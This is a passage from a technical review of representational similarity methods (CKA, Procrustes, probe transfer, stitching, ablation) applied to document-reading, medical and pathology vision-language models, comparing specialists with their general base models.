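The third row is the most relevant to specialised VLMs. It covers 100 models fine-tuned from one BERT checkpoint on the same data, with different random seeds. They did about equally well on ordinary test sentences, but their accuracy on the misleading ones ranged from 0 to nearly 60 per cent. All three measures detected some of this difference from ordinary sentences alone, and CKA detected the least. Two VLMs specialised for documents from the same base model could likewise have a high CKA and still fail on different kinds of unusual page.

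No measure predicted much in the last two rows. Results for image classifiers on corrupted photographs were just as poor, at 0.06 for Procrustes and 0.04 for CKA. Ding and colleagues recommend Procrustes because it was close to the best measure on most tests, although on the language tests it was only slightly ahead of CKA on average (0.58 against 0.56).

Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, compared vision models' individual predictions as well as their accuracy. They tested 19 models, including untrained versions of four architectures, on 20 image sets, among them silhouettes, faces and flowers. For each set, they trained a linear classifier on each model's activations, mostly from the layer before the output. They then scored every pair of models with eight representational measures and nine behavioural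 ones, such as whether two models make mistakes on the same images.

| Measure | Correlation with behavioural similarity |
|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 |
| RSA | 0.53 |
| Linear prediction | 0.30 |
| CCA | 0.22 |

The behavioural measures agreed with one another much better (mean correlation 0.85) than the representational measures did (0.58). Bo and colleagues attribute the weak result for linear prediction to its flexibility, since it can predict an untrained network's activations quite well from those of a trained one.

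The high correlations for Procrustes and CKA are probably due in large part to the untrained models. Bo and colleagues also measured how well each score separates trained from untrained networks, in units of the scores' spread. Procrustes scored 3.73, while CCA and linear prediction scored less than 0.6. Untrained networks also behave very differently from trained ones, so any measure that separates the two groups will correlate with behaviour. olmOCR 2 and Qwen2.5-VL are both competent models, and Bo and colleagues leave such finer distinctions to future work. Their behavioural tests also use linear readouts, and Harvey and Lipshutz had already shown that CKA measures the average agreement of such readouts.

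In both studies Procrustes did at least about as well as CKA overall, and it takes little extra computation, so it makes a good second measure. If CKA is high and Procrustes is much lower, the agreement probably comes from a few large components. But no similarity measure can replace a test of function. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) shows analytically for deep linear networks that functional and representational similarity do not always occur together.

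### Probing both models and moving a probe between them

The simplest test of function is to train the same kind of linear probe on each model, for example to predict whether a page contains a table or which of ten words appears in its heading. If the probes for both models are more accurate than controls trained on shuffled answers, the information is available in both models. If only one is, the other model has lost the information, holds it at another layer, or encodes it in a way that a linear probe can't detect.

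Even if probes succeed on both models, that doesn't show that the models encode the information in the same way, or that either of them uses it. Separate probes would find the page type in models A, B and C, although it has much less weight in C.

Moving a probe from one model to the other is a stricter test. The researcher fits a linear map from the second model's activations to the first's on one set of pages, trains a probe on the first model, and applies it to the second model's mapped activations. The researcher then has to compare the accuracy with chance and with the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the second model. If the moved probe does nearly as well as the direct one, the linear map preserves the information the probe needs, even though it was fitted without the probe's labels. If the moved probe fails while the direct one succeeds, the second model has the information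 but the map doesn't preserve it, either because the models encode it differently or because the map was fitted on too few pages.

A probe trained on Qwen2.5-VL, the base of olmOCR 2, is worth trying on olmOCR 2 without a map first. If it works directly, fine-tuning left the probe's direction in place. If it works only through a map, fine-tuning moved the direction but kept the information.

### CKA and probe transfer in small language models

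The LessWrong post on Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia models compared debiased CKA with this kind of transfer. These were text-only language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, not VLMs. The experiment is still useful here because researchers have rarely run both tests on the same models.

The author recorded activations for 10,000 text prompts at nine depths in each of six models. For all four pairs from different families, the observed CKA was higher than in any of 500 shuffles, so the similarity was real, though small. The author then fitted linear maps on general text for two pairs, one within the Llama family and one between Gemma and Qwen, and moved probes through them:

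| | Llama-1B to Llama-3B | Gemma-2B to Qwen-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Highest debiased CKA | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| News about sport or not | 97% | 71% |
| Toxic or harmless text | 74% | 64% |
| Positive or negative review | 67–75% | about 50% |
| Next token | 59% | 5% |

Guessing gives 50 per cent on the three yes-or-no tasks. Within the Llama family, the moved probe for sport came within two points of one trained directly on Llama-3B, and the moved probe for the next token reached 93 per cent of the direct probe's accuracy. The transfer from Gemma to Qwen was too weak to be useful in practice. The result of 5 per cent for the next token makes the transfer look worse than it was, because the two models predict the same token so rarely that the author puts the ceiling at about 10 per cent.

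The results are consistent with transfer succeeding at a CKA near 0.9 but not near 0.2. Two pairs are too few to show where between those values transfer starts to work. The Llama models also share a tokenizer (the software that divides text into tokens), which raises both scores.

One result suggests that the weak transfer across families was partly due to the maps. When the author fitted the Gemma–Qwen map on the news texts instead of general text, which should have made the task easier, accuracy on news about sport fell from 71 to 50 per cent. A full map between these models has about 3.5 million entries, so it can easily overfit a small set of texts. The weak transfer may therefore understate what the models share.

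### Stitching two models together

Stitching tests whether one model can continue from the other's intermediate results. The researcher runs an image through the early layers of model 1, converts the activations with a small stitching layer s, and passes them to the late layers of model 2. Training adjusts only s. The stitching penalty is the error of the combined network minus the error of model 2 on its own.

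Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) used a linear stitching layer on image classifiers in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*. Stitching networks of the same design but with different random starting values added at most about 3 percentage points of error at any layer. In one comparison, CKA between a network trained with labels and another trained mostly without them ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers, yet stitching them never added more than 3 points of error. The two measures can disagree like this partly because a stitching layer can drop features the task doesn't need, whereas CKA counts them.

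The penalty has interpretable units, and it depends on which network supplies the early layers. Bansal and colleagues found that the early layers of a wide network improved a narrow one, but not the reverse.

A stitched network can succeed without reproducing the representation that the late layers normally receive. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) stitched a classifier to itself with a layer that initially changed nothing, then trained that layer to lower CKA while keeping the accuracy. CKA fell below 0.7, but accuracy hardly changed. They also stitched separately trained networks together and fitted the layer in two ways. Fitting it to reproduce the second network's activations worked fairly well at many depths but failed badly at others, while training it on the task worked at almost every depth. During training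 on the task, performance improved even as the activations matched less closely.

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that stitching sometimes succeeded where the success was hard to interpret as similarity. They trained 16 small classifiers with 10 to 18 layers on photographs in ten classes, then stitched every block of each network to every block of every other. A layer could replace nearly any layer at an earlier relative depth in the receiving network, although they had expected each layer to fit only its counterpart and perhaps its neighbours.

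Hernandez and colleagues suggest that late activations may retain enough information about the image, or that the stitching layer may "hack" the receiving network by producing unnatural activations that happen to trigger the right class. They tested the second idea by measuring how far the stitched activations were from the expected ones. The difference was usually in the predicted direction, but too small to confirm the idea.

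A more flexible stitching layer makes all this worse. To sort photographs into ten classes, the late layers need only the answer, in any form that leads to the right output. A stitching layer with several nonlinear layers could work out the class from barely processed pixels, and the success would reflect what the stitching layer had learned. The usual control is to replace model 1's early layers with untrained ones. If the stitched network still works, the stitching layer is too powerful. Bansal and colleagues found a high penalty in this control, especially at later layers. Hernandez and colleagues' linear layers mostly passed the same control but still gave their puzzling result, so a researcher should also stitch layers that ought not to match.

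There is no settled way to train the stitching layer. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that training on outputs can be too forgiving, because the layer can exploit irregularities in the receiving model's decision rule. Matching activations only at the join can be too strict, because it penalises differences that don't affect the later layers' output. The paper proposes matching activations at every layer from the join to the one before the output.

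The work closest to VLMs is *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026), which covers CLIP, SigLIP 2, DINOv2 and DINOv3, general vision models like those VLM developers use as encoders. Simple stitching failed, but training the stitching layer to match the receiving model's final features worked better. The stitched models also outperformed controls in which a model was stitched to itself, so the extra layer alone doesn't explain the gain.

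Full transcription would be a harder test than ten-class classification, since the late layers would need information about nearly every character on the page. The layers of olmOCR 2 and Qwen2.5-VL have the same width, so a researcher could join the early layers of one to the late layers of the other without a stitching layer. Success would show that fine-tuning left the two halves compatible, but it wouldn't be evidence of convergence because the models have a common origin. PaddleOCR-VL and Qwen2.5-VL would need a trained layer that also converts between two ways of dividing up the page, and a failure could come from that conversion.

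### Ablation

Ablation can show which parts of a model an ability depends on, which probes and stitching can't. The researcher switches off one part, for example by replacing an attention head's output with its average over many pages, and measures which abilities get worse. If the same ablation in a specialist and its base model destroys transcription but leaves image captions intact, both models rely on that part for reading. If it harms transcription in only one of them, the other may use a different part for reading or have a backup. As a control, the researcher should also switch off randomly chosen heads in the same layers, because removing any few heads may cause some damage.

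In a matched comparison, the researcher can ablate the same head in both models. If the models have unrelated origins, the researcher has to find the relevant heads in each one separately, and even a perfect result shows only that both models have parts with the same role. The text-recognition heads that Baek and colleagues identified are an obvious place to start.

### Claims and the evidence they need

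| Claim | Least evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The models group pages alike | Debiased CKA above the shuffled and pixel baselines, on more than one image set, and still high without the largest components |
| The models place the same pages next to each other | Neighbour overlap well above k/(n − 1) for several values of k |
| Fine-tuning on documents changed how the model represents documents in particular | Lower debiased CKA and Procrustes similarity with the base on pages than on photographs, by more than the sampling error, and a smaller gap for a specialist in another domain |
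| Both models contain a certain kind of information | Probes that beat shuffled-answer controls in both, on held-out pages |
| Both models encode it in linearly related ways | A probe moved through a map fitted on other pages, nearly as accurate as a probe trained directly |
| One model can use the other's early representations | A low stitching penalty with a linear layer, and a high one for untrained and badly mismatched layers |
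| The models rely on corresponding parts for the same job | Ablations in both that remove the same ability, and do more damage than ablating random parts |

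## Two document-reading models compared with a general model

Researchers have run few of these tests on document-reading models. Bouwens has published the only CKA comparison of OCR specialists (GLM-OCR and PaddleOCR-VL) with a general VLM (Qwen3.5-2B). Every pair of models scored above 0.90. Two other studies, of attention heads and of the depth where text affects the language model, give some evidence about how such models read.

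### Three models with separate origins

The three models come from different developers and, as far as their documentation shows, share no parameters. Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University developed GLM-OCR. Duan and colleagues trained its vision encoder on tens of billions of image-text pairs to fill in hidden parts of images, match images with captions, and imitate a larger encoder that the company already had.

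At Baidu, Cui and colleagues built PaddleOCR-VL from parts of two existing models and updated all the parameters during training. To label training documents automatically, they used an older OCR system to draft transcriptions and larger multimodal models to improve them. PaddleOCR-VL therefore learned partly from the output of general models, which is one way a specialised model could end up resembling them.

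Qwen3.5-2B has a language model with 2 billion parameters and 24 layers. Eighteen of the layers use linear attention, which compresses all earlier tokens into a fixed-size summary. The other six use ordinary attention, which can single out one earlier token. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, says in the model card that it trained the model on images and text together from an early stage.

Bouwens gives PaddleOCR-VL's size as 1.5 billion parameters, but Cui and colleagues describe a model with 0.9 billion, and the later 1.6 release also has 0.9 billion. The figure may be a misread version number, since Duan and colleagues list a release called PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 among GLM-OCR's competitors. If so, Bouwens tested a later checkpoint than the one Cui and colleagues describe, and anyone repeating the comparison would need to know which checkpoint Bouwens used.

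It also matters whether the models received whole pages, because both specialists normally parse documents one region at a time. GLM-OCR also takes whole pages when extracting fields such as the total on an invoice, and PaddleOCR-VL's training included some page-level text with a simple layout. But *GutenOCR* (2026), which tested PaddleOCR-VL's VLM without its layout model, says the VLM was trained to recognise page elements, not to detect layout. Whole pages would be unusual input for this VLM, and its representations of them might depend more on general appearance than its representations of cropped regions do.

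### CKA above 0.90 on 300 pages

Bouwens ran 300 pages from RVL-CDIP through each model. RVL-CDIP is a public collection of greyscale scans in 16 categories, including letters, forms, invoices, scientific articles and file folders. The first principal component accounted for 84.0 per cent of the variance in PaddleOCR-VL and 63.7 per cent in Qwen3.5-2B, the lowest share of the three models. CKA was marginally higher between specialist and general model than between the two specialists.

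If training on documents produced a distinctive internal organisation, the two specialists should resemble each other more than they resemble Qwen. The reported scores don't show this pattern. But the abstract on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML doesn't include the exact scores or their error margins. It also doesn't specify the layers, pooling, prompt or CKA estimator, so it isn't clear whether the scores describe the vision encoders, the language models or both.

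Bouwens also introduces a Document Structure Modularity Index. The abstract doesn't define it, but a higher value presumably means that different aspects of document structure occupy more separate directions. PaddleOCR-VL scores 0.774, GLM-OCR 0.715 and Qwen3.5-2B 0.704.

Bouwens points out that both specialists score higher than the general model. However, GLM-OCR is only 0.011 above Qwen, while the two specialists are 0.059 apart. Even if the index had nothing to do with specialisation, the general model would come last of three a third of the time. The models also rank in the same order by index as by how concentrated their variance is, so the index may partly measure concentration.

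### What the variance shares imply

The published variance shares allow some rough checks on the CKA scores. The estimates below are not Bouwens's. They assume that Bouwens computed linear CKA on the same activations as the variance shares. This may be wrong, because the abstract ties at least some of these figures to an unspecified "bottleneck" in the model.

Chance can't explain the scores. The effective dimension can't exceed 1/p², where p is the first component's share of the variance. This limit is 1.42 for PaddleOCR-VL and 2.46 for Qwen3.5-2B, so the average score after shuffling 300 pages is at most √(1.42 × 2.46)/299, or about 0.006. Bouwens reports "effective ranks" of 2.0 and 3.8 for the same two models. Both exceed these limits, so they must come from a different formula.

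A single shared direction, on the other hand, could explain the scores. Suppose that the first components of PaddleOCR-VL and Qwen3.5-2B agree perfectly across the 300 pages and that the models have nothing else in common. By the decomposition into components, CKA is then

0.840 × 0.637 × √(D_X D_Y),

where D_X and D_Y are the effective dimensions. The result depends on how the rest of the variance is distributed. It is lowest, about 0.85, if a single second component carries all the rest in each model, and it approaches 1 if the rest is spread thinly over many directions. One common definition of effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the variance shares. If Bouwens used that definition and the smaller components decline steadily, the score would be about 0.96. So a CKA above 0.90 is what one would expect from two models that agree on one contrast between pages and disagree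 about everything else.

If the assumption about the activations holds, the score still implies that PaddleOCR-VL and Qwen3.5-2B share their main contrast between pages. If their first components were uncorrelated, agreement among the remaining components could raise CKA to 0.65 at most. A score above 0.90 requires a squared correlation of at least about 0.8 between the first components.

That contrast could be as simple as how much of the page is covered in text, which varies a great deal in RVL-CDIP because it includes both nearly empty file folders and densely printed articles. It could also be layout or page size. Any of these properties might produce similar components even in untrained networks.

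The difference between the specialist-to-general and specialist-to-specialist scores is probably too small to interpret. When one component dominates, CKA behaves much like the squared correlation between two lists of 300 numbers. If those numbers are normally distributed, a score of 0.90 would have a standard error of about 0.01. Comparing the scores on the same pages would reduce the error of the difference, but a few extreme pages would increase it.

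### Reruns that would decide between the explanations

The pages and all three models are public, so anyone could test the explanation without training anything.

| Rerun | If the models share only one simple direction | If they agree more widely |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the first component, both separately in each model and as one contrast from both | CKA falls close to its new baseline | CKA stays well above it |
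| Use pages of one kind with similar amounts of text | CKA falls sharply | CKA falls much less |
| Correlate the first components with ink coverage, number of lines and page size | One property explains most of each component | No simple property does |
| Give the same pages to untrained copies | CKA is about as high | CKA is much lower |

The first rerun is the most informative, and it is also the easiest because it needs only the activations already recorded. The results could also be mixed. For instance, the models might share one direction for density and another for tables, which the score after each removal would show.

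The comparison also needs a second general VLM of about the same size, to show whether scores above 0.90 are normal for any two competent VLMs on these pages. Recomputing the scores on repeated random halves of the 300 pages would give an error margin for the small difference between the pairs.

### The attention heads that copy text

None of these reruns would show how the models read. *From Retrieval to Recognition* (Huangfu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) directly studied whether OCR training builds a new reading mechanism or reuses one that general VLMs already have.

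They looked for attention heads that focus on the right part of the image while the model transcribes it:

1. The model transcribes an image, and the researchers keep only the output tokens that match the correct text exactly.
2. For each of these tokens, they mark the image tokens that cover the corresponding characters.
3. They replay the transcription and record where each head directs the most attention. If that position is one of the marked image tokens, the head scores a hit.
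4. A head's score is its number of hits divided by the number of tokens in the correct text, averaged over all images.

They applied this to GLM-OCR, PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 and a third specialist, MinerU2.5, using 400 images each of text, tables and formulas. To check that the ranking was stable, they ranked the heads separately on two sets of 160 images. The two rankings shared at least 19 of their top 20 heads for every model and type of content.

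A head can attend to the right characters without contributing to the output, so Huangfu and colleagues also switched off the top 20 heads on 80 further images. As a control, they switched off five random sets of heads, each with the same number of heads per layer as the top 20. The text score is an error rate, so 0 is perfect, while a perfect score for tables and formulas is 1.

| Content | Model | Intact | Top 20 heads off | Random heads off |
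|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text (error) | GLM-OCR | 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| | MinerU2.5 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| | PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| Tables | GLM-OCR | 0.96 | 0.06 | 0.93 |
| | MinerU2.5 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| | PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 | 0.98 | 0.11 | 0.95 |
| Formulas | GLM-OCR | 0.98 | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| | MinerU2.5 | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.98 |
| | PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.93 |

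GLM-OCR has 256 heads in its language model and PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 has 288, so 7 or 8 per cent of the heads are essential for most of the transcription. MinerU2.5 transcribed plain text almost as well without its top heads, perhaps because other heads can take over. Many of the top heads serve all three kinds of content: 11 of the 20 in GLM-OCR, 16 in MinerU2.5 and 14 in PaddleOCR-VL-1.6.

### Reading as copying

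Text-only language models also have retrieval heads, which find a passage earlier in the text and copy it. Huangfu and colleagues looked for these heads in two general VLMs, Qwen2-VL-2B and Qwen3-VL-2B, by hiding a short passage in a long text and asking the model to repeat it. They then ranked the same models' heads for OCR. Between 13 and 17 of the top 20 OCR heads were also among the top 20 retrieval heads, compared with about one expected by chance.

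In Qwen2-VL, each ability also depends on the other's heads. Switching off the top 20 retrieval heads raised the error rate for text from 0.11 to 0.62. Switching off the OCR heads reduced recall on the hidden passages from 0.91 to between 0.25 and 0.40, depending on which kind of OCR was used to rank the heads. Switching off the heads common to both rankings lowered accuracy on questions about objects in photographs by less than a percentage point. This drop wasn't significantly larger than the one from switching off random heads, so general damage to vision probably doesn't explain either result.

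The evidence from Qwen3-VL is weaker. Switching off its top 20 OCR heads had no effect on retrieval. Switching off the top 27 reduced recall from 1.00 to 0.41 for the table ranking and 0.34 for the formula ranking, but only to 0.97 for the text ranking. So in this newer model, the heads that are important for transcribing plain text are not essential for copying from it, although the two rankings overlap.

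A further experiment tested what the heads transmit, using pairs of images that differed in a single character, such as a score of 3 in one and 8 in the other. While Qwen2-VL processed the first image, the researchers left each head's attention unchanged but replaced the information it picked up at that character with information from the second image. This shifted the output probabilities towards the second image's character in every pair, and far more than with random heads. The same replacement elsewhere in the image had almost no effect. But the shift never changed the model's answer, so these heads carry only part of the information about the character.

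In general VLMs, by contrast, Baek and colleagues found that reading text in images activates more heads than retrieval does, and that these heads are qualitatively distinct from retrieval heads. The difference in tasks may partly explain the disagreement. Baek and colleagues' models answered questions about a piece of text in an image, whereas Huangfu and colleagues' models transcribed all of the text. Nobody has run both procedures on the same models and images, so the extent of the overlap is uncertain.

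### What OCR training changed

To see what specialisation does, Huangfu and colleagues fine-tuned both general VLMs on 12,000 OCR examples and ranked the heads again. The table gives the number of heads that stayed in the top 20, then the rank correlation across all heads.

| Model | Text | Tables | Formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 18 (0.92) | 18 (0.94) | 18 (0.87) |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 17 (0.93) | 20 (0.94) | 19 (0.89) |

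Fine-tuning barely changed which heads attend to the characters. In Qwen2-VL, it reduced the text error on held-out images from 0.080 to 0.013 and raised the table score from 0.61 to 0.84. This is good evidence that a general model can become better at OCR without new reading heads.

It is weaker evidence about specialists in general because the training was so light. Huangfu and colleagues used LoRA, which keeps the original parameters fixed and adds a small, restricted correction to them. Training such a correction on 12,000 examples leaves little room for a new mechanism to develop. olmOCR 2 was trained on more than 20 times as many pages and also received reinforcement learning, while PaddleOCR-VL's developers trained every parameter on about 32 million examples. In Qwen3-VL, the fine-tuning didn't even improve performance on plain text, where the error rate went from 0.016 to 0.017.

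The two versions of each model also received different prompts. The general version had detailed instructions for each task, while the fine-tuned one had a short label such as "Table Recognition:". This does little to weaken the finding that the heads stayed the same, since changing the prompt would be more likely to reduce the agreement than to create it. It's a bigger problem for the changes Huangfu and colleagues report in how much each head contributes, because the prompt could have caused some of them. Running both versions with both prompts would separate the effect of the prompt from that of fine-tuning.

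Tables in Qwen3-VL are an example of such a change. The top 20 heads were the same before and after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, switching them off lowered the table score by 0.28, about as much as switching off random heads did (0.23 and 0.28 in two sets of controls). Afterwards, it lowered the score by 0.44, compared with 0.07 or less for random heads. The general version may have been so unreliable at writing tables in the required format that switching off any heads disrupted it. The test set had only 35 tables, so the numbers are rough. Still, the same heads can stay top-ranked while their importance for the output changes a lot.

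Another limitation is that the method counts a hit only when a head attends to visible characters. It excludes output such as the tags that mark a table's rows and cells. If fine-tuning created heads that track columns or reading order, the rankings wouldn't include them.

### The depth at which text matters

The results of Baek and colleagues and of Huangfu and colleagues concern individual heads. Steinberg and Gal instead looked for directions in the activations that carry information about text. They recorded how the activations changed when they painted out the text in 315 photographs, and computed the principal components of these changes at each layer. They then removed the largest components from one layer at a time and measured how much worse the model became at answering questions about text.

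For text in photographs, the most damaging layer came much earlier in Phi-4 and InternVL3.5-4B than in Qwen3-VL-4B. Phi-4 and InternVL3.5-4B feed in image information only at the first layer. Steinberg and Gal attribute the difference to Qwen3-VL's DeepStack design.

The pattern is less clear for other kinds of image. The table shows the depth of the most damaging layer and the fall in accuracy in percentage points. OCRBench is a mixed set of OCR questions. InfoVQA, the closest of the three sets to documents, contains infographics with complex layouts.

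| Model | Photographs | OCRBench | InfoVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 50% (−70) | 83% (−31) | 11% (−22) |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 93% (−62) | 93% (−20) | 93% (−72) |
| Phi-4 | 25% (−44) | 3% (−4) | 31% (−18) |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 6% (−75) | 6% (−69) | 49% (−29) |

On InfoVQA, Qwen3-VL-4B peaks early and InternVL3.5-4B peaks halfway through, which reverses the pattern for photographs. Qwen3-VL-2B has the same architecture as the 4B model but peaks near the end on all three sets. Because the directions came from photographs, the peaks on the other two sets may also reflect where those directions still apply rather than where text matters most. There is good evidence that the depth of the peak differs between models, but it seems to follow from the architecture only for photographs, and even there Qwen3-VL-2B is an exception.

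Removing the text directions also had different side effects. In Qwen3-VL-4B, it raised accuracy at counting objects from 91 to 96 per cent and lowered accuracy on spatial questions by 2 points. In InternVL3.5-4B, it lowered accuracy on spatial questions from 69 to 25 per cent. Information about text is therefore easier to separate from other visual information in Qwen3-VL-4B than in InternVL3.5-4B, even though both can read.

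Steinberg and Gal's results also support a simple explanation of Bouwens's scores. At layer 17 of Qwen3-VL-4B, one component accounted for 72.9 per cent of the variance in the changes caused by painting out the text. A single direction can't distinguish thousands of words, so this one probably registers mainly the presence or amount of text. If other VLMs have such a direction, it would dominate their representations of pages that range from nearly blank to densely printed. A researcher could test this by painting out the text on Bouwens's 300 pages and checking whether the changes follow each model's first component.

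### Similarity at different levels

The best-supported similarity is that a general model and its lightly fine-tuned version read with nearly the same heads, which Huangfu and colleagues found in two models and for three kinds of content. There is also fairly good evidence that unrelated models share a method of reading. In specialist models from three developers, transcription depends on a small set of heads that attend to the characters being copied, although MinerU2.5 can read plain text without most of them. These heads play the same role in each model but are in different places.

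Agreement about page layout has the weakest support, because it comes from a single study with few published details and may amount to one direction in the models' representations. It is also little evidence of how the models read single characters, the information transmitted by the heads that Huangfu and colleagues identified.

Qwen3.5-2B and PaddleOCR-VL may read quite differently despite their high CKA. Qwen3.5-2B has 48 ordinary attention heads, eight in each of six layers, compared with 288 in PaddleOCR-VL-1.6. It must either do all its copying with those 48 heads or do part of it through linear attention, which works differently. Nobody has yet looked for OCR heads in Qwen3.5-2B.

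The most useful next comparison would be between olmOCR 2 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, because olmOCR 2 is a fully developed specialist whose base model is available. Researchers could compute CKA and rank each model's OCR heads using the same pages and prompt. If the heads stayed the same while CKA fell on documents, fine-tuning would have changed how the model groups pages without replacing its method of reading. If CKA stayed high but different heads copied the text, a high CKA would not reliably indicate that an explanation of how the general model reads also applies to the specialist.

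## Medical, pathology and robot-control models compared with general ones

Developers have published several medical and robot-control models along with the general models they started from, so researchers can make the matched comparison still missing for olmOCR 2. Few researchers have used CKA for this. Most of the evidence comes from probes, other similarity measures and experiments that block or replace part of a model.

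### Medical models and their bases

*MedProb* (Nourbakhsh, Yang and Rios, 2026) compared 14 medical VLMs with general VLMs that have the same language model and vision encoder, using probes instead of CKA. Each model received a medical image, a question and the possible answers from one of three public question sets. At every layer, the researchers recorded the activations for the last input token and trained a linear classifier on up to 1,000 labelled examples to pick the right answer. They used separate validation questions to choose each model's best layer. The table gives the medical model's probe accuracy minus the general model's, in percentage points, averaged over the three sets.

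| Medical models | General models | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B, 27B | Gemma | −4.92, −0.95 |
| Med-Flamingo 9B | OpenFlamingo | −1.93 |
| BioMed versions of three models | InternVL3-1B, Llama-3.2-11B, Qwen2-VL-2B | +2.36, −2.30, +0.05 |
| LLaVA-Med 7B | LLaVA | +0.17 |
| MedVLThinker 3B, 7B, 32B | Qwen2.5-VL | +2.16, +1.15, +1.65 |
| MedMO 4B, 8B | Qwen3-VL | −1.65, −0.19 |
| MediX-R1 2B, 30B | Qwen3-VL | +11.31, +3.72 |

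The median difference is 0.1 points, and eight of the 14 differences are smaller than two points. The pathology set has 500 questions, so an accuracy of 85 per cent on it has a standard error of 1.6 points. Sampling alone could therefore produce many of these differences.

The small MediX-R1 model is the clear exception. Nourbakhsh and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, which its developers used instead of ordinary fine-tuning, may shape clinical representations more effectively. The modest gains of MedVLThinker, which was also trained with reinforcement learning, are consistent with this. But MediX-R1's developers also trained it on the training portions of the same three question sets. It gained 11.3 points over its base model's 80.3 per cent, reaching about 92 per cent, well above the 87 per cent of the best general model in the study, which has 32 billion parameters. Familiarity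 with the question sets could explain part of that result but not all of it, because MedMO's developers used the same sets and MedMO gained nothing.

The probes also depend only partly on the images. When the researchers replaced every image with a blank one and retrained the probes, accuracy for Llama-3.2-11B fell from 82 to 67 per cent on one question set, but only from 76 to 68 on another. Qwen3-VL-8B gave similar results. On the second set, the images add only about seven points to the accuracy a probe can reach from the text. The researchers ran this control on two general models and no medical ones, so any gains the medical models showed could have come from the wording of the questions.

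Nourbakhsh and colleagues report layer-by-layer accuracy for one pair of models. MedVLThinker-7B is slightly ahead of Qwen2.5-VL-7B in the early layers, with 71.4 against 69.1 per cent at layer 8, and slightly behind from layer 9 onwards. It peaks at 79.5 per cent at layer 22 and then declines, while the general model peaks at 80.4 per cent at layer 28. They conclude that medical training speeds up early processing without enriching the deeper layers. A one-point gap is weak support for that conclusion, especially since the medical model is 1.15 points ahead when the comparison uses each model's best layer and all three question sets.

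Medical training may have changed the representations even if probe accuracy is equal, because two models can encode the same information and still have a low CKA, as toy models A and C do. Computing CKA on the activations from the 14 pairs would show whether medical training rearranged the image representations without adding information.

Another possibility is that medical training mainly changes how a model turns its representations into answers. General models could improve in this way, because they answer much less accurately than their activations allow. Gemma-4B chose the right answer 57 per cent of the time when prompted, while a probe on its activations reached 79 per cent. Some of that gap arises because the probe learns from labelled examples and the prompted model doesn't. But when the researchers fine-tuned models on the same data, the probes still did better on two of the three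 question sets. However, medical training doesn't seem to have changed output much either in the two pairs for which the paper's main table gives both prompted scores. MedMO-8B scored 1.9 points below its base, and MediX-R1-30B scored 2.9 points above its base.

### Image encoders for chest X-rays

Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026), in *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, did compute CKA, but between image encoders instead of whole VLMs. Their main experiments use one small convolutional network, ResNet-18, with three kinds of pretraining:

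- labelled everyday photographs from ImageNet
- chest X-rays without labels, using a self-supervised method called BYOL
- chest X-rays paired with radiologists' reports, using the image-text method CLIP

Keeping the architecture fixed removes one of the usual confounds in a comparison of separately trained models.

On chest X-rays from the NIH collection, linear CKA was 0.81 between the ImageNet and BYOL encoders, 0.79 between BYOL and CLIP, and 0.74 between ImageNet and CLIP. BYOL was thus slightly closer to the encoder trained on photographs than to CLIP, the other encoder trained on X-rays. If training on X-rays produced a distinctive organisation, BYOL and CLIP should have been the most similar pair. Bouwens's specialised OCR models showed the same pattern.

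The differences are small, and the paper doesn't report error margins, the number of images, the layer or a shuffled baseline for them. Chance similarity is probably low, because ResNet-18 produces 512 numbers per image, which would put the baseline below 0.1 with more than about 5,000 images. The shared inputs are a bigger concern, because X-rays vary in exposure and patient position, and even an untrained encoder would respond to both. The paper also doesn't say whether the encoders had already been trained further on NIH labels, which could have made them more alike.

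In the same study, Bouaziz and colleagues froze two of the encoders, trained a linear classifier on top of each to recognise diseases in NIH images, and applied it to X-rays from another hospital's collection. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the classifier ranks a random image with the disease above one without it. The AUC was 0.82 for the ImageNet encoder and 0.87 for the BYOL encoder. A CKA of 0.81 is therefore compatible with a noticeable difference in performance, although the researchers no longer have the results of individual runs and do not claim that the difference is statistically significant.

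### Six pathology models and a general one

Pathology is the one medical field here where specialised models look different from a general one. In *Comparing Computational Pathology Foundation Models using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Mishra and Lotter (2025) studied six encoders for images of stained tissue: three trained on images alone (UNI2, Virchow2 and Prov-GigaPath) and three trained on images with captions (CONCH, PLIP and KEEP). For comparison, they added a version of DINOv2 trained on everyday photographs. The models have unrelated origins and differ in size and training data.

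Mishra and Lotter used 50,000 small patches from 1,000 slides covering four types of cancer, divided into five batches of 10,000. They took each encoder's final vector for every patch and compared the encoders within each batch using representational similarity analysis, with ordinary distances and rank correlation. This correlation averages zero when the patches are shuffled, so it doesn't have the bias of standard CKA. The spread across the five batches gives an idea of the sampling error.

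UNI2 and Prov-GigaPath were the most similar pair, with a correlation of 0.555 (0.531 to 0.575 across batches). Each pathology model's average correlation with the other five was between 0.42 and 0.52. DINOv2 had a correlation of at most 0.3 with five of the six pathology models, but 0.503 with PLIP. PLIP had the smallest training set, about 208,000 captioned images, which may have left it closer to an ordinary vision model. Training method was a poor guide to similarity. CONCH and KEEP were both trained with captions, but each was most similar to Prov-GigaPath, which was trained only on images.

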